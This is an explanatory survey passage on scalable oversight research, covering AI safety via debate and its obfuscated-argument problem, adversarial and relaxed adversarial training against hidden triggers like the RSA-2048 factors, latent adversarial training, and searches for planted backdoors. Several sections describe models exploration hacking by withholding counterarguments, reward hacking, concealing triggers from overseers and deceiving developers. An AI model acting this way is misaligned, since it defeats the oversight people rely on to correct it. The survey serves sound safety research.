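ARC's riskier bet is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Christiano takes some encouragement from the history of mathematics, in which people have found and reliably explained thousands of interesting phenomena by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated ones, and he hopes it can find their explanations too. The comparison may be too favourable, since mathematicians tend to study patterns simple enough to describe, while gradient descent keeps anything that lowers the loss. Christiano still puts the odds of the bet succeeding at less than even, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

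He has also said that, if the work succeeds, ARC should be able to predict how often one chess program will beat another from a given position, using less computation than playing the games would take. ARC is prepared to abandon an explanation method if the computation it needs grows faster than the computation needed for training. Winer would count continued failure on simple examples with learned structure as "a huge red flag", and in June 2026 ARC didn't fully understand any non-trivial example of this kind. Christiano thinks that if the bet is going to fail, there is a significant chance that ARC will know by August 2027.

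## Does an equally trained opponent find every flaw in an argument?

ARC's explanations may be as large as the models they explain, in which case nobody could read and judge them. Debate keeps a person as the judge and gives the model an opponent. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue over a question in front of a judge weaker than either, and training both to win.

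### The debate game

Two copies of a model receive the same question. Each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A judge then decides which copy gave the most true and useful information, and one copy's win is the other's loss. The model improves by playing against itself, much as AI systems learned to play Go.

In one example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, advise a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that might change the judge's mind. The debate follows a single path through a huge tree of possible arguments, but if both debaters made their best move at every point, the result is evidence about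 the whole tree. Similarly, a beginner can count the score at the end of a game of Go and learn who played better without understanding the moves.

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The same optimizer trains the liar and the critic, which can share one set of weights, so the critic should be able to expose any flaw that the liar can exploit. Irving and colleagues accept that a much stronger liar might get away with its lies, and rely on self-play to keep the two sides equal. They also suggest showing each debater the other's internal activations, as informed oversight requires. They expect this to make intentional lies trivial to discover, though perhaps not to refute.

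### What optimal play assumes

The main theoretical support for debate comes from complexity theory. Replace the judge with any algorithm H that runs in polynomial time. On its own, H can answer only questions that are easy to compute. If a single AI system may supply evidence x, H can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check. An opponent who may reply to x extends this further, and so does each extra turn. With a polynomial number of turns, Alice can win exactly when

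> ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, Alice can make a first statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can make a second statement, and so on until the judge accepts her answer to the question q. Irving and colleagues show that for every problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge will get the right answer if both debaters play optimally. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

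Suppose Alice and Bob debate how many primes there are below 2^n. Alice states the total and how many of those primes are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob says which. They split that half in two and repeat. After about n rounds only one number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. For n = 1,000, about 1,000 rounds settle a dispute over the number of primes among roughly 10^301 numbers.

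But Bob has to know which half is wrong. The best method Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes takes about 2^(n/2) steps, or more than 10^150 for n = 1,000. The theorem shows that a refutation exists and that a weak judge can check it. It assumes that the critic can find it, because "optimal play" means that a debater finds a winning statement whenever one exists, however long the search takes.

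They present the result as an analogy and don't expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They also knew of no theory showing that self-play settles on optimal play. For example, both debaters might become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again.

"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate using a small neural network as the judge. The judge saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, while both debaters saw the whole image. One debater committed to the true label and the other to a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels, but the honest debater won 88.9% of debates when the debaters chose the six pixels. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Before each move, a debater simulated 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge, so the experiment provides little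 evidence about flaws that are hard to find.

### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that when people debated physics questions under rules like these, a dishonest debater could often build an argument for a wrong answer that both debaters knew was flawed, although neither knew where the flaw was. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

A simple illustration uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Two debaters argue over whether it has any factors besides 1 and itself. The honest debater cites a test showing that it isn't prime, with a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater argues that it is prime by picking a number X and claiming that there are no prime factors below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which one could factor the number.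 The honest debater can only reply that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the proof.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain why factoring is so much harder than checking a proof. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. To build one, the dishonest debater picks a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim is true and implies the answer, then defends it the same way. After enough repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support the wrong answer.

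Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must hold, and exactly one is wrong. A critic with no idea where the error is can only challenge a step at random, which succeeds 0.1% of the time. If the critic instead picks one of ten parts, then one of ten subparts, then one of ten steps, the chance is the same, because 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 is 1/1,000. The critic would have to check 950 steps for a 95% chance of finding the error. A dishonest debater making this argument wins 99.9% of single challenges, and an honest debater with 1,000 sound steps wins 100%, so training gets almost no signal favoring honesty.

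Equal training doesn't help the opponent find the flaw, because the liar doesn't know where it is either. Building an argument that contains an error somewhere takes much less search than locating the error. The judge can't just reject long arguments, since honest ones can also be long and depend on every step.

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could verify any conclusion with an argument whose steps people understand, even if the argument was exponentially long. They concluded that judges can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to check in full, or robust enough to survive many errors. They doubted that such arguments exist for many important decisions. Experts are often justified in being 90% sure of a conclusion even when they couldn't write out an argument for it that a layperson could check, because their confidence comes from having seen many similar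 cases.

### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) sets a stricter standard, requiring that the honest debater be able to win in polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computation. It represents human judgement as a black box that answers questions without revealing how it reaches the answers.

In the basic protocol, one debater carries out a computation and writes down every step. The other names a step it believes is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation takes T steps and each question for a person has length l, the honest debater needs time O(T log T), the judge needs O(l log T), and the number of human judgements stays constant as T grows. The protocol uses cross-examination, in which debaters can question separate copies of each other that can't communicate.

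When an argument is written out in 1,000 steps, the critic checks them all, finds the bad one, and asks a person to judge it. The liar in the RSA example can't hide the flaw, because "no factor below X" is no longer an acceptable step. It would have to write out the divisions, and there could be more than 10^300 of them.

This depends on two demanding assumptions. The debaters must produce a full argument that careful human analysis could verify, and they must predict very accurately how people would judge any step of it. In a further theorem, the debaters can propose and justify their own solution, but the justification must still be of polynomial length.

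People also disagree, so a separate theorem treats each human answer as random. It requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz, which means that if every probability in the black box shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most Kδ. The honest side then wins with probability at least 3/5, using O(K²) human judgements. For example, a debater reviewing studies of caffeine and learning might estimate that three-quarters of people would call a certain study flawed. If the opponent objects, human raters judge the study, and the first debater wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to three-quarters. The method no longer saves human judgements when the computation is too sensitive to small shifts in these probabilities, because K can be as large as T, the number of steps. For 1,000 steps, K has to be well below √1,000, or about 32, to save judgements.

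*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) explores related protocols with a single prover and no opponent. None of this work covers an expert's hunch with no written argument behind it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether an honest debater could have an efficient strategy when the full argument is too long to write down.

### Putting probabilities on subclaims

Prover-estimator debate tries to handle such arguments by asking less of the critic. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice splits her claim into q subclaims. Bob gives a joint probability distribution over which subclaims are true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this for d levels until they reach a claim that a person can judge. Alice earns a reward proportional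 to Bob's error, but only if she is right about its direction.

Suppose Alice has hidden one false subclaim among ten and doesn't know which it is. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 10% chance of being false. His probabilities imply that her conclusion is certainly false, even though each subclaim is 90% likely to be true. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. Alice can't benefit from the flaw because she can't locate it, and if she hides it again at the next level, Bob's error falls to about one percentage point.

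A dishonest Bob could use the same tactic against a sound argument by claiming that one subclaim is probably false without saying which. To prevent this, Alice needs an argument that doesn't depend too delicately on any subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a decomposition ρ-stable if, whenever the answer to each subclaim changes with probability at most ε, the overall answer changes with probability at most ρε.

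For example, suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that a majority do. To overturn the majority, about a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong. If the wrong studies are chosen at random from the favourable ones, each favourable study is wrong with probability 1/4 and the result always flips, so ρ is 4. In the 1,000-step argument, one wrong step placed at random flips the result, but each step is wrong with probability 1/1,000, so ρ is 1,000.

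The main theorem has two parts with different assumptions:

- Completeness: if Alice can correctly answer every question in some ρ-stable decomposition, then by being honest she can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob, however powerful. If each of these two conditions holds for a share 1 − γ of questions, the guarantee covers at least a share 1 − 2γ.
- Soundness: for every strategy that Alice might use, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward to at most Pr(Alice is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η. Alice's argument doesn't have to be stable for this part.

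An honest Alice whose only arguments are unstable will therefore tend to lose, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. For questions of length n, the stated bound on Bob's size is O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²) operations, each of which may consult Alice's strategy. The number of subclaims, q, has to stay small because the factor q·2^(3q) is 128 for two subclaims and about ten billion for ten.

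The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The construction repeatedly corrects Bob's estimates wherever Alice could tell them from the truth, but each correction requires true answers that would take exponential computation to obtain. Developers can't run this procedure, so they have to hope that ordinary training finds such a Bob another way. Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's, and the guarantee holds on average over questions. The July 2026 revision corrected an error in the original main theorem, which had defined stability using conditional probabilities.

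A later protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), removes some of these weaknesses. Alice says which of her subclaims are true, and loses at once if her argument is more sensitive than an agreed limit ρ. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim to pursue, using probabilities he can calculate from the structure of her argument. In the drug example, he picks one of the favourable studies at random. If the majority claim is false, at least a quarter of those studies can't support it, so he has at least a 25% chance of picking one of them.

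Bob doesn't need to know which subclaims are false to catch a false claim with probability at least ρ^(−d) over d levels. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that probability is at least 1 in 1,024. If each level had 99 subclaims, checking everything would mean judging about 9.5 billion of them. The guarantee applies to every individual question, and each side does best by being honest, whatever the other does.

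Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if human judgement is a black box and every final claim needs its own judgement. To be right with probability 1 − δ, the critic and judge together need at least (1 − 2δ)ρ^d judgements, whether from people or from the critic's predictions of them. For the 1,000-step argument, being right 90% of the time takes at least 800 judgements. An equally trained critic therefore can't make debate work on an obfuscated chain just by choosing its challenges more cleverly.

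Mathematical proofs are chains of this kind. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring computer-verifiable proofs for mathematical subclaims and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

### Will training find the winning strategy?

These theorems show which strategies would win, but debaters have to learn those strategies. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters who don't know how the judge decides and must work it out from verdicts. They argue that learning matters more than raw computation, because an AI system's advantage over people may come mostly from having learned things that people haven't.

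In one example, there is a single question with two possible answers, and the proposer can support either answer with a strong or a weak argument. The judge always returns the true answer if the argument is strong, but returns whatever answer the opponent names if it is weak. The proposer starts with a random combination of answer and argument and changes it only after losing. A quarter of the time, it starts with the false answer and the weak argument.

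An opponent could defeat this combination by naming the other answer, but it may not do so if developers train it to minimise its worst-case losses. In the worst case, the proposer has an irrefutable argument and the opponent loses every round, so all the opponent's strategies score equally well. It may therefore repeat the proposer's answer, in which case the proposer keeps winning and never changes that answer. Over T debates, the expected number of wrong answers is then at least T/4, but the proposer's expected number of losses is at most 1.5, so training would appear to have succeeded.

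The problem disappears if the opponent's objective counts only losses it could have avoided. But in another example, half the answers can still be wrong even with this objective. Two debaters who cooperate to learn what the judge accepts make at most one mistake in that example. The examples are artificial and show only that such failures can happen.

Judges who make mistakes add a further difficulty. Lechner and colleagues construct problems that cooperating debaters can learn with d mistakes if the judge is perfect. If k of the judge's verdicts are wrong, the debaters make a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. In standard online learning, where the learner is normally shown the right answers, each wrong label adds roughly the same number of mistakes, however hard the problem is.

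Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what developers would have to establish before relying on debate. Their imagined system does AI research inside a company, in a sealed datacentre that the company regularly resets. The argument for its safety makes four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could gain much by adopting a different policy.
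2. At any such equilibrium, the system is rarely wrong.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the system is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

The first claim assumes that if efficient winning debaters exist, gradient descent can find them in a realistic time. The only evidence for this in the sketch is that equilibria are quick to compute for games small enough to write out in a table, and Buhl and colleagues consider that evidence weak. They add that turning knowledge gained through heuristics into step-by-step arguments could require enormous argument trees.

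Training can also reinforce only what the debaters try. In exploration hacking, a model avoids trying something that would earn a high reward so that training won't reinforce it. A debater might, for example, never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. The safety case therefore requires "exploration guarantees", or evidence that the models aren't passing up much reward. One idea is to keep training Bob while holding Alice fixed, and see whether her reward falls. Another is to use formal explanations of the kind ARC is working on, but this would rest on a second matching claim that is still unproved.

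Buhl and colleagues didn't know how to obtain a robust exploration guarantee, and they left the evidence for stability blank. They assumed that the system wasn't capable enough to manipulate its own training. They also expected judges' random errors to average out and worried mainly about systematic ones. Lechner and colleagues give some reason to doubt that random errors average out. In one of their examples, wrong verdicts placed at random cause at least 1.5 wrong answers each, on average. Buhl and colleagues concluded that a strong argument for safety from debate wasn't yet possible.

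### Can models state the flaws they detect?

Debate also needs models to put their doubts into words. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues measured this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They had a model write several answers to a question and compared three scores. G is the average quality of the answers. D is the quality of the answer chosen by the model's discriminator, which rates answers directly. C is the quality of the answer chosen based on the severity of the model's critiques. If D is higher than C, the model can recognise some flaws that it doesn't state in a usable form.

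The measurements suggested that even large models had knowledge that didn't appear in their critiques. But on addition, alphabetising and a reading-comprehension task, C was higher than D, partly because a person checked whether each critique was valid, while the discriminator had no such help. A small or negative gap therefore doesn't show that a model's critiques contain all its knowledge.

Later work found that how researchers score critiques matters. *RealCritic* (2025) reports that some earlier benchmarks counted a critique as good if it reached the right verdict on a solution, which a model can do without finding the mistake. *RealCritic* scores a critique by whether it leads to a better solution. *DeepCritic* (2025) reports that models' step-by-step comments on mathematical solutions tended to be short and often repeated the solution's own reasoning. Its remedy was to train critics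 on longer examples, in which a model comments on a step and then criticises its own comment.

*LEDGE* (2026) separates finding a flaw from fixing it. A critic looks at a generated image and writes an instruction for correcting it, and a second model edits the image. With the ordinary critic's instructions, 51.6% of images passed an automatic check, compared with 64.9% when the instructions came from an oracle. The editor was the same, so the 13.3-point gap is due to the critic. Training the critic against the oracle helped even for objects it hadn't seen in training, raising their pass rate from 50.3% to 59.1%, compared with 64.4% for the oracle. Better training recovered much of what the critic had missed, but it relied on a reliable source of correct critiques, which a debater facing an obfuscated argument doesn't have.

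Debaters that are copies of the same model may also share blind spots. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) tested how well models find errors in reasoning about audio recordings. Only two of the models were better at finding errors in their own reasoning than in other models' reasoning, and some of the best critics overall were noticeably worse on their own. This suggests that debaters trained through self-play, though equally strong, could both miss certain mistakes.

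Experiments with whole debates have given mixed results. In the studies up to 2024 that Buhl and colleagues review, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, such as a text that only they could read. It had not done so when everyone had much the same information, which is closer to the situation debate is meant for. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favourable, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found a difference between human and weaker AI judges. This could matter in practice because people don't have time to judge every debate in a large training run, so developers would use AI judges for most of them.

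Kenton and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train models. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI model gives the rewards, and reward hacking means earning those rewards without doing the task well. Models trained through debate hacked rewards less than models trained in the standard way. Kenton and colleagues name tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically as an important next step, since people would most need debate to work there.

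## Can an adversary find every situation in which a model would misbehave?

A debater looks for the flaw in an argument it can read, whereas in adversarial training an adversary has to produce an input on which a model would misbehave. Developers train the model to behave well on that input while the adversary looks for another, and they continue until it finds none.

The matching claim is that if training can produce a model that misbehaves in some situations, an adversary trained with similar resources can find those situations. If so, developers can trust a model when a strong enough adversary finds no misbehavior.

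### Rare failures and average loss

Developers need an adversary because a model with a good average loss can still fail on rare inputs. Suppose they test a model on n random inputs without seeing a failure, then use it on m more. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Evan Hubinger (2019) calculates that the chance of at least one failure in use is m/(m + n + 1), if the developers began by treating every failure rate as equally likely. After a million clean tests, that chance is about 1% for 10,000 uses, 50% for a million and 99.9% for a billion.

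The risk is smaller if a single failure is survivable. If lasting harm takes three failures, a 1% chance falls to roughly one in a million. But both calculations assume that the inputs the model receives in deployment come from the same source as the test inputs, and a deceptive model would search for differences between them.

A model can also have many failures that random testing almost never reveals. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a network that learned to tell which of two spheres a point was on. The spheres had the same centre, radii of 1 and 1.3, and many dimensions. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million others. Yet the boundary it had learned was an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that, along most of its axes, did not lie between the two spheres as it should have.

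This is possible because errors on different axes cancel out. Suppose the ellipsoid extends 0.9 from the centre along half of its axes and 1.5 along the other half, so that every axis is wrong. The network divides each coordinate of a point by the ellipsoid's extent along that axis, squares the results and adds them up. If the total is below 1, it assigns the point to the inner sphere. The total is about 0.84 for a random point on the inner sphere and about 1.42 for one on the outer sphere, so the network classifies both correctly. But for a point on the inner sphere that lies exactly along a short axis, the total is 1/0.9², or 1.23, and the network misclassifies it. An adversary that can read the network's parameters can construct such a point immediately.

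The matching claim holds easily in this example, but it is less plausible for a large model with many kinds of failure. Christiano imagines a model whose Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find. An adversary with 1,000 times the budget would find only about ten more failures. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* adds that attackers may search with more resources than the developers used in adversarial training, so matching the training budget might not be enough.

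Christiano makes the task more manageable by asking only for acceptable behaviour. He wants a standard that doesn't make training much harder, but that is strict enough for people to be happy with a model that always meets it and does well on average. An honest mistake or a failure to do anything useful is acceptable, but deceiving the developers might not be.

### Triggers that nobody can produce yet

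Christiano's standard counterexample is a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. An adversary could understand this model perfectly and still be unable to produce an input that makes it misbehave.

Extra resources don't help much. According to *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks factoring records, nobody had factored RSA-2048 by 1 December 2026. The site estimates that factoring it with the best known non-quantum method would be about 35 billion times as hard as factoring RSA-896, the 270-digit number that Weis factored. That implies it would take about a trillion GPU-years.

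The model is still dangerous, because someone may publish the factors later. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that two factoring records were broken in quick succession in September 2026. A model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-896 could have passed every test in August and misbehaved by the end of September.

Hubinger points out that the same problem arises for any condition that is easier to recognise than to bring about. One of his examples is a model that waits for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. In 2019, an adversary couldn't even have shown that such an input existed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof that runs to 17 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified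 it the next day. A model with this trigger could now encounter the proof in ordinary use.

So if factoring is hard, the matching claim is false in the worst case when it requires the adversary to produce the input that triggers misbehaviour. An overseer that only has to recognise the trigger when it arrives has an easier task, but it can't use the trigger to correct the model beforehand.

### Describing a situation instead of producing it

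Christiano proposed relaxed adversarial training, which makes the adversary's task easier. The adversary only has to describe a situation, in what is called a pseudo-input, and an overseer judges whether the model would behave unacceptably if the description were true. For example, anyone can write the pseudo-input "The input contains the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors.

Some descriptions of inputs have to be off limits to the adversary. If it could propose "an input that would make the model want to kill everyone", any model that could ever go wrong would fail, even if it went wrong only on inputs it will never receive. Christiano therefore wants a set of pseudo-inputs on which a model can feasibly always behave acceptably and an adversary can easily find any failures.

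Hubinger starts from a version in which the adversary and the overseer are both the model itself, amplified in some way, for example by a person who can consult it. Developers ask the amplified model for a pseudo-input on which the ordinary model is particularly likely to do something unacceptable. They then ask the amplified model whether the ordinary model would do so, and penalise the ordinary model if the answer is yes.

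A yes-or-no penalty treats a situation that will probably arise the same as one that almost certainly won't. Hubinger replaces it with an approximation of the probability that the model will behave unacceptably in use:

> P(unacceptable) ≈ max over α of P(α) × P(unacceptable | α)

Here α is a pseudo-input, P(α) is the probability that an input the model receives in use fits α, and P(unacceptable | α) is the probability that the model behaves unacceptably on an input that fits α. The adversary looks for the α that maximizes the product of these probabilities, and that product becomes the penalty. Developers no longer need a strict rule against far-fetched pseudo-inputs, because P(α) will be small for such pseudo-inputs.

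The product is the probability that α is true and the model misbehaves, so it can't exceed the total probability of misbehaviour. It equals the total if α is true of every input on which the model misbehaves. Suppose a model has ten separate triggers, each appearing in one input in a million. If α describes only one trigger, it accounts for a tenth of the risk, while "the input contains at least one of these ten triggers" accounts for all of it.

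### What the overseer has to know

To estimate P(α), the overseer needs to forecast the world in which people will use the model. In the factoring example, it has to judge the probability that someone will factor RSA-2048 and the model will see the result. The forecast can be quite uncertain, as long as the overseer doesn't overlook a situation that is likely to arise.

This factor also separates triggers that matter from those that don't. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it receives a text that SHA-512, a standard method of scrambling data, turns into 512 zeros. Such a text very probably exists, although nobody has proved it. But finding one by trial and error would take about 10^154 attempts, so P(α) is close to zero and the overseer can ignore the trigger. By contrast, an overseer that treated a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as equally unlikely in 2019 would have badly underestimated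 its probability.

P(unacceptable | α) is harder to estimate because the overseer can't run the model on inputs that nobody can produce. It has to infer from the model's internals how the model would behave on them. For example, a model might multiply pairs of numbers from its input, compare each product with RSA-2048, and switch to harmful behaviour if they match. An overseer that can see this mechanism can put the probability close to 1 without factoring RSA-2048.

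The adversary can shift work from one estimate to the other, but can't eliminate it. If α is "any input", P(α) is 1 and estimating P(unacceptable | α) is the original problem. If α is "an input on which this model misbehaves", P(unacceptable | α) is 1 and estimating P(α) is the original problem. A useful α contains information about how the model works, so either the adversary or the overseer has to understand the model.

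Hubinger gives some reason to think this is feasible. A condition that the model can't detect shouldn't affect its behaviour, so the overseer only has to consider conditions that the model can detect. The overseer, as an amplified version of the model, should know what those are. But this argument relies on the same kind of assumption as ascription universality, and Hubinger concludes that the overseer would need to know more about the model than the model knows about itself.

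Christiano also argues that gradient descent can make part of a network competent only if that part does something during training. A model that will later pursue a harmful goal competently must therefore use parts that are already active in training, and in some sense it must already be checking whether to start pursuing that goal. The model with the factoring trigger, for instance, checks every training input for the factors. An overseer could observe this check on ordinary inputs, even though it always comes out negative.

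But the check could be obfuscated so that the overseer can't tell what it tests for. A reader of Hubinger's proposal worried that penalising visible misbehaviour would train models to hide it. Hubinger replied that the penalty only has to work before the model becomes deceptive. Until then, he argued, gradient descent might overfit to the overseer's judgement, but the model wouldn't be trying to fool the overseer. He considers overfitting a solvable problem. Christiano is more cautious about training against what an overseer sees inside a model, because many rounds of this could remove the failures that people understand and leave the ones they don't.

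A misaligned model might also be a dishonest overseer of itself. Hubinger suggests having an older, trusted version inspect newer ones. If it finds a problem, developers can search back through the saved versions for the point where the problem began, and retrain from just before it. This works only if the older version inspects the newer ones before they become able to deceive it.

Even with an honest overseer, four things have to be true:

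1. If the overseer puts the risk below some limit, the risk really is below it.
2. For every model whose risk is above the limit, there is a pseudo-input that would convince the overseer of this.
3. The adversary can find that pseudo-input without too much difficulty.
4. Training can find a good model that the overseer can be confident is good.

The second and third conditions are less demanding than they look, because the overseer starts out uncertain and the adversary needs only a plausible failure that the overseer can't rule out. Hubinger therefore considers the fourth condition the most important, since the overseer would reject even a perfectly safe model that it couldn't understand.

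The matching claim therefore now requires training to find a model that performs well and that an overseer can understand, instead of requiring the adversary to find the factors of RSA-2048. Developers could reward models for being easy to understand, or give them a design that separates knowledge about the world from goals. Hubinger thinks relaxed adversarial training is unlikely to work without a transparency method that keeps models competitive.

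### Changing the model's internal state

Latent adversarial training is a simpler form of relaxed adversarial training. While the model processes an ordinary input, the adversary changes some of the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Developers train the model to behave well despite the changes.

Suppose one activation in the model with the factoring trigger is 1 when the input contains the factors of RSA-2048 and 0 otherwise. To see what the model would do if it received the factors, the adversary only has to change that 0 to a 1. It can find the activation by following gradients, even if nobody knows what the activation represents.

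An adversary with complete freedom to alter a model's activations could always make it misbehave. For example, it could make any language model write "kill" by pushing the last layer's activations towards that word. Developers therefore have to limit the adversary, perhaps by barring it from the last few layers, letting it alter at most 10% of the activations in any other layer, and limiting the size of each change. Limits that are too tight may prevent it from imitating a real trigger, while limits that are too loose may let it create internal states that no input could produce, so that developers end up correcting failures that would never happen. For instance, it might turn a safe model's ability to predict a hostile opponent into hostile behaviour.

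The method would also fail if the model spread the trigger over many activations in an obfuscated form. It is most likely to work early in training, when a switch between good and bad behaviour may still be simple enough to find.

Tests on language models in 2024 gave some support to the idea. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, reported that latent adversarial training could remove planted backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. This shows that an adversary can sometimes correct a failure without finding the input that causes it. The tests used ordinary backdoors, though, not ones whose triggers can be found only by solving a hard mathematical problem.

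### Estimating rare outputs in language models

Developers could also try to estimate a model's rate of misbehavior without finding an example, which is how the Alignment Research Center plans to estimate catastrophe rates. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested this approach on small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They compared two kinds of estimate for outputs too rare to measure by ordinary sampling.

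One method was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change. Suppose a model fails when, and only when, its input starts with one particular word, which happens once in 50,000 inputs. If developers start half of their samples with that word, half of the samples fail. The word is now 25,000 times as common as usual, so they count each failure as 1/25,000 of a failure. The estimate is 1/2 × 1/25,000, or one in 50,000, which matches the true failure rate.

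The other kind of estimate extrapolates from the model's internal values on ordinary inputs to the extreme values that would produce the rare output. Both kinds did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling relies on finding inputs that make the output more likely, so it has the same weakness as an adversary. In the factoring example, it would have to sample the factors.

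### Searching for planted triggers

Researchers can plant triggers in a model to measure how well an adversary finds them. In 2026, Hughes, Xing and colleagues did this in a few hundred language models. When the trigger appeared, some of the models stopped refusing harmful requests, and others changed the sentiment of their answers.

The defender in these tests had the model's weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but couldn't see the training data. Hughes and colleagues argue that the search is hopeless if the defender doesn't know what behaviour to look for, because models have countless harmless responses that work like backdoors. For example, a model that sees "Respond Spanish:" will answer in Spanish.

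Knowing the behaviour helped less than one might expect. Models have an internal direction associated with refusing requests, but its strength was too similar in clean and backdoored models to tell them apart. The defender could also test words one at a time, using a list of likely triggers and 12,000 random entries from the model's vocabulary. The planted trigger scored highly in most of the models. But many other words also made the models comply with harmful requests, and in one model the planted trigger ranked near the middle.

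A method that uses gradients to build a prompt did worse. It found text that made the models misbehave, but it never recovered the planted trigger, and neither did a variant that also took the refusal direction into account. Hughes and colleagues then scored each word in the vocabulary, partly by how sharply it disrupted the weights responsible for refusals, and recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

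The gradient method met the matching claim if the claim requires only finding some input on which the model misbehaves. But training the model to behave well on that input might leave the planted trigger working, so finding such an input isn't enough for developers who want to remove the backdoor. The scan that found 42% of the triggers also relied on the triggers being short enough to list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 entries, there are 10 billion possible two-word triggers and a million billion possible three-word triggers. A trigger that depends on the input's meaning rather than on particular words might not be on any list.

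It was easier to tell that something was wrong with the models. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, planting a backdoor changed accuracy by between −7.5 and +10 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Hughes and colleagues consider such crude backdoors unrealistic, since developers would probably notice the side effects before releasing the model. They expect defences that fail on these backdoors to fail on more sophisticated ones too.

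## If a network uses a piece of knowledge, can an interpreter read it?

An adversary has to find an input on which a model misbehaves, while an interpreter has to work out what knowledge a model contains from its activations on inputs it has already received. The matching claim for interpreters is that if an optimizer can train a network to use a piece of knowledge, an overseer with similar resources can learn to read that knowledge.

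### The readout argument

The argument for this claim has three steps:

1. If a network's output depends on a variable, such as whether the diamond is still in the SmartVault, its later layers must extract that variable from the activations of earlier layers.
2. The later layers therefore contain a decoder for the variable, so a decoder exists that is no more complex than they are.
3. Gradient descent already learned this decoder once, while training the network. It should be able to learn a similar one for an overseer who trains a probe, a small model that takes activations as input and predicts the variable.

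*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) starts from the same premise, that a model has to represent a secret internally to act on it. But the premise covers only variables that the network uses. If a predictor tracks nothing that corresponds to a diamond, the argument gives no reason to expect a simple decoder for diamonds, and the direct translator might itself be a long computation.

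*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) turns the argument into a rule that a probe should have the same form as the part of the network that reads the activations. A more powerful probe might compute the variable on its own, and a weaker one might miss information that the network can extract.

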